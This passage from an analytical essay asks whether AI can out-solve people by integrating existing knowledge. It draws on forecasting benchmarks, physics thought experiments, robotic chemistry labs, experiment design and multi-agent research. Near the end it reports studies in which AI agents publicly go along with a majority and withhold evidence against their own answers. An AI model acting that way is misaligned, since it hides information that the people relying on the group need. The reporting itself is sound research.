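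Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, calculated how much difference this makes on ForecastBench's scale, where higher is better.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---:|
| Always answering 50 per cent | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price exactly | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, in 2024 | 75.6 |
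| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the baseline models were almost guessing. Even with it, they did worse than if they had just repeated it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none clearly did better after a correction for the number of tests. The test is slightly harsh because it uses a price ten days newer than the one forecasters saw. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the market, and the superforecasters had seen the prices too. The evidence for parity therefore holds up, but only the best entries seem to add anything to the information already in the market price.

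Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, attributes the leading systems' success in catching up to the breadth and speed of their research. Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and monitored Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels. The forecaster says an agent can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, but that agents sometimes miss connections other forecasters would make. If he is right, their advantage so far is mainly in retrieving and aggregating information, and people may still be better at parts of integrating it.

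AI may also be weak at predicting what would happen under some condition. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. In tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts at the Forecasting Research Institute believed that AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. This is the kind of forecast policymakers need most, since they want to know what their choices will change.

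### What would refute Narayanan and Kapoor

Parity is consistent with the prediction that AI wouldn't forecast meaningfully better than trained people. A tie is what one would expect if both had reached the limit, but one would equally expect it if a fast-improving system were just now passing people. The two explanations make different predictions about the next few years. If AI keeps improving at other tasks while its forecasts stay level with those of the best people, the limit will look real. If giving the same system more sources keeps making its forecasts better, some of the remaining error was reducible.

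*AI and Its Consequences* proposes a test that AI would pass by either beating superforecasters who work without AI or getting a lower Brier score than a respected forecasting platform on a representative set of questions. The essay gave AI a 60 per cent chance of passing by the end of November 2026. In the summer Metaculus results, published on 1 December, AI tied with the Pros, which falls short of a pass.

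A convincing refutation would have to be stricter in some ways. The human forecasters should be a team able to discuss and update its forecasts with ordinary software, because Narayanan and Kapoor mention teams with simple tools. The questions should be about politics and world affairs, and should concern events that have not yet happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes several earlier claims of superhuman forecasting that relied on past events, where a model may find the answer in its training data or in a misdated search result.

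The contest would also need to be large. Suppose the difference between the two sides' Brier scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the AI's true advantage is 0.01. Detecting an advantage *d* when the standard deviation is σ, with the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of success, takes about

7.85 × (σ/*d*)²

questions, or 785 in this case. The superforecasters' score on ForecastBench's market questions rests on 57. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) has published forecasts from political experts, Metaculus and three AI companies side by side, but the experts' forecasts cover only six of the events.

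## Problems whose missing facts must be collected

Only a trial could show whether fish oil helped people with Raynaud's. Many hard problems likewise depend on facts that are in no paper or database because nobody has made the measurement. (People know some other facts but have never written them down, such as how a technician keeps an unreliable machine working.) Missing facts differ from chaos and irreducible error because someone can collect them. Premise 4, the claim that bringing facts together solves the problems, depends on how far a very good reasoner could get without collecting them.

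### Physics from three frames of video

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about the risks of AI, gave a very optimistic answer in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average person is as clever as our brightest students, the stars begin to flicker, one each second. After about six weeks they have delivered some 4.2 million bits. Scientists work out that the bits form a grid, and after years of study they narrow the explanations to two. The grid is either a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or a kind of computation. Ten years later a second grid arrives, which fits the first theory and rules out the second.

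Yudkowsky argues that Einstein came nowhere near making full use of the data he had. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

Yudkowsky is right about the quantity of information. He accepts that finite data limits what anyone can deduce, but argues that the limit is very far away. Each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so a thousand ideal bits would pick out one theory from 2¹⁰⁰⁰. One frame from a basic webcam, with 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, has more than 7 million bits, while the equations of general relativity fit on one line.

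But very few of those bits have anything to do with gravity. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, replied in 2023 that many theories fit the same frames. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might have an unseen property like electric charge. Two apples that fall side by side don't visibly move towards each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's idea that masses attract. To keep that idea, the machine would have to assume an enormous mass outside the picture.

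Bayes' rule shows why more frames wouldn't help. For any two theories *A* and *B*,

*P*(*A* | frames) / *P*(*B* | frames) = [*P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*)] × [*P*(frames | *A*) / *P*(frames | *B*)]

If both theories predict the same frames, the last factor is 1, and the odds don't change however long the video runs. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's predictions by at most about one part in a billion. Over a one-metre fall, that is about a nanometre, while one pixel of the webcam's picture covers about two millimetres.

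titotal makes a similar calculation for the pull between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart. His figure for their acceleration is about ten times too small, but the corrected one hardly helps Yudkowsky. In ten seconds each apple would move just over a nanometre, and by titotal's estimate a gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder than the other apple does. Henry Cavendish measured such a force in the eighteenth century only by building special equipment, with a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out the wind.

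So a superintelligence could think of the right theory and still have no reason to believe it. It might well list general relativity among its hypotheses, since mathematicians had invented the geometry it uses before Einstein needed it, but the list would also contain a huge number of other theories that fit equally well. Yudkowsky himself says that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, and most of what a webcam records isn't correlated with the facts that would distinguish these theories. Even in his story, people use the second grid to eliminate the wrong theory, and they later benefit from the aliens' experiments by reading their physics papers.

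titotal agrees with the story's more modest lesson, that an AI with the same experimental results could have worked out the laws of physics far faster than people did.

### A new theory with almost nothing to explain

Einstein had few observations that pointed to general relativity. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses this to argue that language models could not have found the theory. He separates three kinds of inference. Deduction works out what follows from assumptions, induction finds patterns in data, and abduction invents a hypothesis to explain something puzzling. He thinks language models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but "structurally incapable" of the abduction that a new theory requires.

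Newton's theory of gravity made almost no errors for induction to correct. Its one known failure was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system that adjusts its theory to reduce prediction errors would have had little reason to change anything. Einstein instead imagined that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and that a physicist in a closed box accelerating through space would feel pulled down as if by gravity. He concluded that acceleration and gravity are physically equivalent. Zahavy believes this step came from imagined physical sensation, which text alone can't supply, and he suggests giving AI simulated worlds in which it can act.

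A good answer to Zahavy is that Einstein had few anomalies to work from but many relevant facts. Experiments had established that all objects fall at the same rate. Maxwell's equations, together with special relativity, implied that no influence travels faster than light, whereas in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the mathematics of curved spaces. None of these facts alone suggests that matter curves space and time, so Einstein seems to have made the discovery by combining a great deal of information.

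Another clue had nothing to do with prediction errors. In Newton's theory, how strongly gravity pulls an object and how hard the object is to accelerate are separate quantities, and the theory doesn't require them to match. Yet Zahavy notes that experiments had shown them to agree to about one part in a billion, a coincidence of roughly 30 bits. A system that looked for unexplained coincidences as well as errors would have had this one to investigate.

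Zahavy anticipates part of this answer by accepting that an AI could plausibly spot the contradiction between Maxwell and Newton, and could derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. But finding a contradiction is easier than resolving it correctly. A machine biased toward simple theories might have added the hypothetical planet Vulcan and stopped there. That would have been sensible, because astronomers had found Neptune in 1846 by assuming that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus's orbit.

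He is right about that gap, but calling it structural goes too far. His evidence is one historical episode, and he doesn't test any model. He also accepts that the ARC puzzles, in which a solver must guess a hidden rule from two to five examples, require an abductive leap. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model of that name scored 97.5 per cent on the first version of the puzzles. Zahavy replies that ARC leaves out the physical simulation, but it is far from obvious that a new theory needs it. A fairer test would be to train a model only on texts from before 1907 and see whether it proposes that gravity and acceleration are equivalent.

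General relativity still had to be tested against new facts. It predicted that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree. Astronomers therefore knew exactly what to measure, but no existing measurement was accurate enough to check the prediction, and they had to wait for an eclipse in 1919.

### When more intelligence stops helping

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, offers a useful way to think about such waits in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks how much more intelligence helps when everything else stays the same, and calls the answer the marginal returns to intelligence. Economists ask the same question about workers and other things a business can add. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing from more pilots. Amodei lists several things that can limit the benefit of intelligence,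 including a lack of data, the speed of the outside world and the need for people's permission. Particle physicists already have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them, so being cleverer might not help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes at least five years.

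Amdahl's law describes the limit on how much extra processors can speed up a computer, and it applies to research projects too. Suppose finding and combining existing knowledge takes 40 per cent of a project's time and collecting new facts takes 60 per cent. If a machine did the first part instantly, the project would still take 60 per cent as long as before, so it would go about 1.67 times as fast (1/0.6). The table gives the result for other projects.

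| Share of the project spent finding and combining knowledge | Speed-up if AI does that part 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI does it instantly |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 5.00 |
| 95% | 6.90 | 20.00 |

AI can make a whole project ten times as fast only if combining information is at least 90 per cent of the work. That may be true of a mathematical proof or the search for the artist of an old sketchbook, but it can't be true of a drug that needs years of trials. If combining information is 40 per cent of the work, making that part instant instead of ten times as fast speeds up the project very little, so a lab in that position would gain more from a second robot than from a better AI.

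AI can speed up some of the remaining work as well. Google Research's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered empirical software* calls evaluating hypotheses a bottleneck and notes that much of that work is writing custom programs for computational experiments. Language models are good at writing such programs. Amodei also expects AI to find ways around many bottlenecks over time, such as by inventing better instruments. He thinks AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, which would require shortening the experiments as well as the reading.

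### A month in a robotic laboratory

In a chemistry project from late 2026, Google DeepMind and the Polish startup Molecule.one connected the Gemini 4 Argon model to Maria, the startup's AI platform, which controls a robotic laboratory. In earlier robotic laboratories, scientists usually chose what to make. In this project, the scientists asked the AI to choose a valuable research direction and gave it some guidance, such as that every step of the reaction should take place in one container to keep costs down.

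The project began on 2 October, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*. Within three days the AI had produced an idea and a detailed plan for removing a single nitrogen atom from a molecule, leaving two common building blocks joined by a carbon-carbon bond. Many drugs contain such structures. On 12 October Maria took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, and chemists then adjusted the plan. The robots started two days later, and Maria finished analysing the data about six days after that.

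The first results were poor. Some promising intermediate products formed, but they did not lose the nitrogen atom as planned. Chemists examined them and found that two ingredients used in nearly all 384 experiments reacted badly with each other. Neither the people nor the AI had foreseen this. One of the AI's experiments had worked, and it did not use that pair of ingredients.

The chemists ran some tests themselves and asked the AI to replace the troublesome ingredient and change other conditions. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that 37 of 96 attempts succeeded in the next round, and that six of a final seven one-container reactions gave the right product. By 1 November the team had established that the reaction worked with a broad range of starting compounds. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports that the whole effort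 took 31 days.

Inc. Russia reports that the team made 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. Their absence from the catalogues doesn't show that they are new to science. The method can also use a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as the specialised alternative, but nobody has yet shown that the method works on an industrial scale.

Maria's half-hour of planning was less than 0.1 per cent of the 31 days, so planning instantly would have saved almost nothing. Even removing the three days that produced the original idea would have made the project only about 1.1 times as fast. AI may still have saved more time than that, because chemists might have needed months to reach the same idea. But once AI does the thinking this quickly, further gains have to come from the laboratory. According to IT之家, Piotr Byrski, who runs Molecule.one, told TechCrunch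 that automating one part of a laboratory creates new bottlenecks around it, which is why his company designed the laboratory and its AI together.

The project is decent evidence that AI can choose a worthwhile chemical problem and use what it has read to find a plausible approach. It is weaker evidence that combining published knowledge can replace experiments. Nobody expected two of the ingredients to be incompatible, and the team found out by mixing them. The AI also misread some of the papers it cited.

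### Choosing the next experiment

Defenders of the claim can reasonably answer the bottleneck arithmetic by arguing that a system good at integrating information can also choose the most informative experiments, so it should need fewer of them. Suppose a project takes ten months, four for reading and six for experiments. Instant reading cuts it to six months. If better choices also halve the number of experiments, the project takes three months, 3.3 times as fast as before. If they cut the experiments to a tenth, it takes less than three weeks, about 17 times as fast. The choice of experiments could therefore matter far more than the speed of reading.

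Information theory provides a way to choose. Let *H* be a reasoner's uncertainty in bits, and let *P*(*r*) be the chance that an experiment gives result *r*. The information the experiment is expected to provide is

*H*(before) − Σᵣ *P*(*r*) *H*(after result *r*)

If exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and all are equally likely to be the one, identifying it takes 10 bits of information. Testing a single compound provides only about 0.01 bits on average, because it is almost certainly the wrong one. Testing a mixture of 512 compounds provides one bit, because it shows which half contains the right one, if the others don't interfere. Ten tests that each halve the remaining candidates are enough to find it, whereas testing compounds one by one takes about 512 tests on average.

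Knowledge from other fields would reduce the number of tests needed by making some compounds likelier than others at the start. If earlier papers made one family of 16 compounds by far the most likely to contain the answer, four tests would probably be enough.

Real problems seldom divide so neatly, and the savings measured on them depend on the comparison. *Functional Genomic Hypothesis Generation and Experimentation by a Robot Scientist* (King et al., 2004) describes a system built to work out what certain yeast genes do. The system grew strains that each lacked a gene, and chose each new experiment by how cheaply it was likely to eliminate wrong hypotheses. This method cost a hundredth as much as choosing at random and a third as much as always doing the cheapest experiment, but it was only about as good as human choices. Few scientists choose experiments at random, so a laboratory couldn't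 expect the hundredfold saving.

A later comparison did find an advantage over experts. In *Bayesian Reaction Optimization as a Tool for Chemical Synthesis*, Benjamin Shields, Abigail Doyle and colleagues (2021) measured the results of a reaction under 1,728 combinations of ingredients, temperatures and concentrations. Fifty chemists and engineers then played a game in which they tried to find the best combination, choosing five experiments at a time. A program played the same game using Bayesian optimisation, which predicts the result of every untried combination, estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and picks experiments that look promising or informative. The people made better first choices, because they knew some chemistry and the program started at random. By the fifteenth experiment the program had overtaken their average, and it always found conditions with a yield above 99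 per cent, which many of the people did not.

The program in that game used no published papers. It was better than people at combining the results of its own experiments, and people's wider knowledge helped them mainly at the start. A system with both abilities should do better than a system with only one, but the game didn't test this. According to Jensen (2025), automated chemistry laboratories now mostly use Bayesian methods to choose their conditions, so AI models that draw on wide reading will be competing with a method that is already good at reducing the number of experiments needed.

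Many industrial laboratories have more to gain. Roch (2025) describes traditional chemical research as slow trial and error that often changes one factor at a time. With five factors that each have two settings, this approach tests the starting conditions and five single changes but misses the 26 combinations that change two or more factors. If two additives work only together, as with conditions A and B in the drug example, the laboratory will reject both. Avoiding that mistake can require more experiments.

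So far, the laboratories run by language models seem to rely on running many experiments. In a project announced in June 2026, OpenAI connected GPT-5.4 to Maria and asked the model to improve an important type of reaction. People wrote the prompts, selected which proposals to test and checked the final result. One proposal was that a mild oxidant called TEMPO would increase the yield of a difficult reaction and reduce a side reaction, and R&D World reports that it did both. The hypothesis was useful, but the project took more than 10,000 experiments in three months, according to XYZ's *The race to build the AI scientist*. A chemist who ran three reactions every day would need about nine years to do as many. This impressive result is evidence that these laboratories can run experiments quickly and cheaply, but it doesn't show that they need fewer of them.

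A pilot run of eight experiments could also have exposed the fault that spoiled the first round with Gemini. Nearly all 384 experiments in that round shared the fault, so together they provided little more evidence than one experiment would have about whether the ingredients were compatible. The pilot would have added a few days, but used only about 2 per cent as many experiments. Counting experiments alone, it would have been worth doing if the chance of a fault that spoiled the whole set was more than about 2 per cent. Using a formula for information gained would not necessarily have led to a pilot, because the formula covers only the possibilities that someone has thought to include, and nobody had included this fault.

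## Comparing one AI system with people who use tools and organisations

Chemists guided the AI in both of the robotic laboratory projects, so neither project shows what the AI would have achieved without them. Whether AI keeps its advantage in combining information over people who have tools and organisations (premise 5) depends heavily on which people and which tools.

### Four comparisons

Suppose the answer to a question depends on two facts found somewhere in 5,000 papers, and an AI system can read all the papers and answer in an hour. One expert reading each paper in 21 minutes would need most of a working year. The table compares the AI with this expert and with three better-equipped alternatives.

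| Who reads the papers | Reading time | Multiple of the AI's time |
|---|---:|---:|
| One expert | 1,750 hours | 1,750 |
| A team of ten who divide the papers | 175 hours | 175 |
| An institution's team of ten, with a search engine that narrows the papers to 100 | 3.5 hours | 3.5 |
| The same team with the same AI | 1 hour | 1 |

The AI is the same in every row, but its advantage falls from nearly two-thousandfold to none. The table leaves out some difficulties with the alternatives. When ten people divide the papers, the two facts will probably go to different readers. The search engine helps only if someone knows what to search for, and people who use the AI have to decide when to believe it.

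Tools matter even more for some other problems. Experienced academics did no better than chance at reading five-way interactions from a graph. Nine colleagues looking at the same graph might not help much, but an ordinary statistics program could calculate the interaction at once.

Popular arguments usually compare AI with individuals. Clifford Sosin, quoted in Noahpinion, suggests talking to Claude Fable 5 for an hour, then to your ten smartest friends, and asking which is smarter. That is a reasonable test for choosing whom to ask for advice. But testing the claim that AI will solve problems people cannot requires comparing it with institutions, because if a well-equipped institute could solve a problem, then people can solve it.

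### Whether tools are enough

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, accepts that machines will have advantages besides intelligence, including speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he says people can get most of these from external tools. In posts from March 2026, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He means, roughly, that intelligence measures how efficiently a mind turns experience into knowledge it can use in new situations, and that this efficiency has a maximum. On this view, making a mind more intelligent is like making a ball rounder, because the improvements eventually become tiny.

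A limit can exist without people being close to it. Heat engines have a maximum efficiency too, but early steam engines turned only about 1 per cent of their coal's energy into useful work. Chollet's comparison with a ball doesn't measure how far people are from the limit.

His point about tools is stronger, but a notebook only stores items, and someone still has to relate them. A computer program can also relate items, if someone knows what to ask it to calculate.

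Noah Smith replies that collaboration limits what people can do with their tools. He argues that people can't pass the diffuse patterns he calls "cloud laws" through the "tiny pipelines of person-to-person explanation", whereas an AI can use them whole.

The protein research shows where he is right. Direct coupling analysis needs 1.8 million numbers for a small protein. Reading them aloud at one every two seconds would take 1,000 hours, and the listener would understand nothing at the end. But the researchers could share the file and the program instead of explaining the numbers to each other. People can therefore use a pattern that none of them can grasp, if they have a tool that finds it.

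Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a tool. Smith takes Chollet to mean computing tools from before modern AI, which would include direct coupling analysis but not AlphaFold. An institution would be at a real disadvantage in predicting proteins' shapes if it had only those older tools, but not if it also had AlphaFold.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Some information is hard for any single mind to collect. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy needs is spread among millions of people. This knowledge is often local and short-lived, as when a shipper knows that a vessel is about to leave half empty. People may be unable to put it into words or statistics, and it may be out of date by the time it reaches a central planner.

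Hayek answered that prices combine this knowledge without any one person having to hold it all. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. The price rises, and manufacturers around the world use less tin or switch to other materials. Few of them know why the price rose, and they can adjust without knowing.

A price can do this because it is a very short message, but it leaves out the reasons. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested when a single number is enough, using probabilities instead of prices. In one task, three AI agents assessed the state of a machine. Each had a private sensor reading that was right 70 per cent of the time, and all of them saw the same inspection report. If the report alone implies odds *O*₀ of a fault, and the agents report odds *O*₁, *O*₂ and *O*₃ after also seeing their own readings, the combined odds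 are

*O*₁*O*₂*O*₃ / *O*₀²

Dividing by *O*₀² stops the shared report from being counted three times. The result was exactly the right probability for all 32 combinations of readings, so the agents lost no accuracy by sending only numbers. The method works because each reading is separate evidence about the machine.

Sharing probabilities was not enough when the answer depended on combining facts held by different agents. In another task, one agent knew what a customer had ordered and another knew the product's specifications. If two kinds of connector are equally common, each agent can report only a 50 per cent chance of a match, like the two doctors who each knew about one condition. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60.

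Prices have the same strength and weakness. Each closed mine or new use for tin affects the price separately, so the price is a good summary of them all. But nobody could have learned from the price of fish oil that the oil might help people with Raynaud's before somebody had made the connection. A mind that had the facts themselves would have an advantage over a market in cases like this.

Smith thinks recording and sensors could also give a machine the unwritten facts. His main example is Zeiss, a German company that makes mirrors for the machines that produce advanced computer chips. He says that if one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high, and that nobody, even at Zeiss, knows how the company makes them so smooth. In his account, a huge number of employees each use small tricks that they may not notice themselves. He infers this partly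 from rivals' failure to steal the method by hacking Zeiss or hiring its staff.

He suggests that American rare-earth refiners, who lag behind Chinese ones, could give workers smart glasses and gloves that record everything they do, and put sensors throughout their plants. AI could then suggest many small changes, and the refiners would keep those that worked.

Sensors would solve part of Hayek's problem, because they can report local conditions immediately. But they record only what happens in front of them. If a technician knows how to deal with a fault that occurs once in ten years but retires before it happens again, the sensors would miss that knowledge. The American recordings also wouldn't contain the Chinese refiners' tricks, which would have to be rediscovered through experiments. Smith told a Noahpinion reader that the whole essay is speculative.

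Zeiss is also evidence that organisations can combine a lot of information. If Smith's account is right, its employees already combine more knowledge than any one of them has, without explaining it to each other.

### Companies made of copies

AI systems could form organisations too, and their members could share knowledge in a way that people can't. Geoffrey Hinton's point about identical copies depends on how they learn:

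1. All the copies start with the same weights.
2. Each copy reads different text and calculates how every weight should change to predict that text better.
3. The copies average these changes.
4. Every copy applies the average, so they all remain identical.

If *w* is a weight, *g*ᵢ is the gradient that copy *i* calculates for it (how fast the prediction error rises as the weight rises), *n* is the number of copies and η sets the size of the step, the new weight is

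*w* − η(1/*n*)Σᵢ *g*ᵢ

If a model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, every copy contributes 16 trillion bits per round, while a spoken sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits.

However, averaging only aggregates what the copies learn. The result is the same as if one model had read all the text in that round, so the copies learn faster but don't get better at connecting what they learn. If one copy reads about Raynaud's and another about fish oil, all of them may end up knowing both findings. They are then like the models Balesni and colleagues tested, which had learned two related facts separately and couldn't combine them without writing out the steps.

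Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who asked why language models had made no discoveries, goes further than Hinton in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines a Google staffed entirely by AIs that can do almost anything a person can. Today the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, must rely on filtered reports and dashboards. In the imagined company, a central AI called "mega-Sundar" would send out specialised copies of itself and absorb what they learned from every customer conversation and engineering decision. The copies could pass it their internal numbers instead of words, with almost no miscommunication. The company could also copy a whole successful team to work on a thousand projects.

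Patel is only 25 per cent sure that this is roughly how such companies will work. He also thinks markets would still be needed, because a company's internal plans can drift away from reality and its profits and losses would show whether they were working. In a footnote, he raises the possibility that having to communicate in words is useful because it forces the speaker to compress information into an actual insight, which would count against Smith's complaint about explanation.

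### AI groups with hidden profiles

Current AI agents share information mostly by sending each other text. Hidden-profile tasks, which most of Stasser and Titus's student groups failed, test how well agents do this. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks.

In one, four agents must choose between going up a hill, crossing a bridge and taking a tunnel. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails up the hill, which makes it look like the worst choice. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't:

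- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A fire has blocked the truck.

The river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel. The hill, which also has a driveway, is the right choice.

| Who decided | Correct with the facts divided, after discussion | Correct with all the facts from the start |
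|---|---:|---:|
| People, on three tasks | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, on the same three tasks | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Average of 15 models, on all 65 tasks | 30.1% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all 65 tasks | 67.1% | 98.1% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts and worse when they were divided among its copies, so its advantage on these tasks came from having all the information in one place. But there were only three tasks, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Li and colleagues also kept most of the tasks only if GPT-4.1 could usually solve them with all the facts and rarely without, which made a large gap likely.

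The agents' main problem was failing to share the facts they had. On 18 of the tasks, making every GPT-4.1 agent reveal all its facts at the start raised accuracy from 4 to 93 per cent. Having each agent give only one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the leading option raised it to 80 per cent. Bigger groups were worse at pooling their facts. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven.

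In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude that agents fail at a different step: they gather enough information but don't combine it correctly. The researchers divided data among 2 to 100 agents and gave them computing problems, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list. The best of three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 37 per cent. It scored 62 per cent when agents could each process their own data and pool the results, but only 12 per cent when any agent might need data from any other. It solved none of these harder problems with 50 or more agents. Liu and colleagues base their conclusion on the many answers that were nearly right. That evidence is weak, because an agent that received nothing from one of 20 others could also produce a nearly correct total.

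Chu and Shen found a clearer case of an agent failing to use information it had. They sent the agent a complete table of 1,024 entries, and it answered only 22 of 25 questions about the table correctly. When they let it reason for longer, it answered all 25 correctly.

### Why agents keep quiet

Agents may also hide their disagreement. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model a group in which only a few agents have the right answer. An agent who disagrees with the majority goes along with it in public with probability *c*, and then comes to believe it with probability *a*. If γ is the net rate at which openly stated disagreement corrects other agents, then after each round the number with the right answer is multiplied by

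1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ

The minority grows only if *c* is less than γ/(γ + *a*). If γ is 0.1 and *a* is 0.3, the threshold is 0.25. The minority then grows by 6 per cent a round if dissenters hide their views 10 per cent of the time. If they hide them half the time, it shrinks by 10 per cent a round and eventually disappears.

In tests of nine models on hidden profiles, the further a group was above its threshold, the less discussion helped. Models that reason before answering were more likely to adopt the majority's answer, and switching off their reasoning made discussion more useful. They also tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence against it, much as people do.

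Groups of AI models can sometimes gain more from discussion than groups of people do. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of small open models with 500 human group chats about a logic puzzle, in which players choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. The AI groups followed majorities more, mentioned less of what only one member had thought of, and settled on an answer sooner. Yet in 50 per cent of discussions between members that were all Qwen3-14B, one of the models, the group's final average score was higher than its best member's starting score, compared with 18 per cent for people.

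### When organising AI helps

Good organisation can make up for a weaker model. In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) divided 16 clues among agents that had to pick the right answer from 12 options. When the agents had all the clues between them, and a fixed procedure checked their reports and put them in one table, a model with 8 billion weights was right every time. Its success rate was 58 percentage points higher than that of a model with 70 billion weights whose agents had no such procedure. The puzzles are artificial, and the winning method works by giving the final decision-maker all the facts, as forced disclosure does in HiddenBench. Han's result therefore supports giving one decision-maker all the information, and shows that doing so can take an organisation.

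Dividing work among AI agents helps with some tasks and harms others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups given the same computing budget. The best groups did 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis that splits into separate parts, and 9 per cent better on web browsing. On planning, where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of group did 39 to 70 per cent worse. A company of AI copies would therefore have to decide which work to divide, as human managers do.

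Mega-Sundar would also have to keep errors out of its shared records. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, gave groups of agents medical and disaster-response problems in which one agent had misleading information. The groups answered 65 per cent of the immediate questions correctly but scored only 43 per cent on reconstructing the underlying facts. The mistakes often didn't affect the immediate question, but when models drew up broader treatment plans from records that still contained errors, 43 per cent of the plans were inconsistent with those based on the correct facts. If mega-Sundar shared everything each copy learned with all the others, it would spread mistakes like these too.

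An example in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) shows that sharing reasons can be valuable but can also lead to errors. Three agents estimated the chance that commitments had exceeded $1.8 billion at 86, 12 and 3 per cent, an average of 34. The first had read about massive demand, while the other two had documents giving the exact total, $1.39 billion. After they exchanged reasons, the first agent revised its forecast and the other two both settled on 8 per cent. But the second agent treated the first agent's revision as further support for its own view, although the revision presumably came from evidence the second agent already had.

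### People with an AI assistant

AI can also help people pool what they know. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each person saw six ratings per candidate, two of which nobody else in the group had. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 summarised the online discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. GPT-5 didn't have the ratings, so it couldn't tell people the answer.

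All three members chose the best candidate in 57 per cent of groups with this help and 33 per cent of groups without it. Accuracy didn't depend on whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. The improvement is large, but the experiment can't show how much of it required AI, because no group tried a simpler method such as pasting everyone's ratings into the chat. Even when GPT-5 wrote to the whole group, the group mentioned an average of only 2.3 of the six privately held ratings for the best candidate.

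Córdova and colleagues didn't test an AI working alone. An AI with all 30 ratings would only need to count each candidate's "exceptional" ones, which a spreadsheet could also do. But the three people would have to share their information with it first. Similarly, an AI can't help a hospital or company by combining facts if staff don't share the important ones.

Once the AI has the facts, people who work with it may do better or worse than it would alone. They could match it by accepting all its answers, but they do worse if they overrule more right answers than they correct mistakes. Suppose the AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. If a reviewer corrects 4 of its 10 mistakes but overrules 6 of its right answers, the total falls to 88. If the reviewer overruled only one right answer, the total would be 93. People can improve on a good AI system's answers only when they can recognise its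 mistakes. Matthew Schwartz could do this in physics, but not in the unfamiliar fields where BootLoops found its connections.
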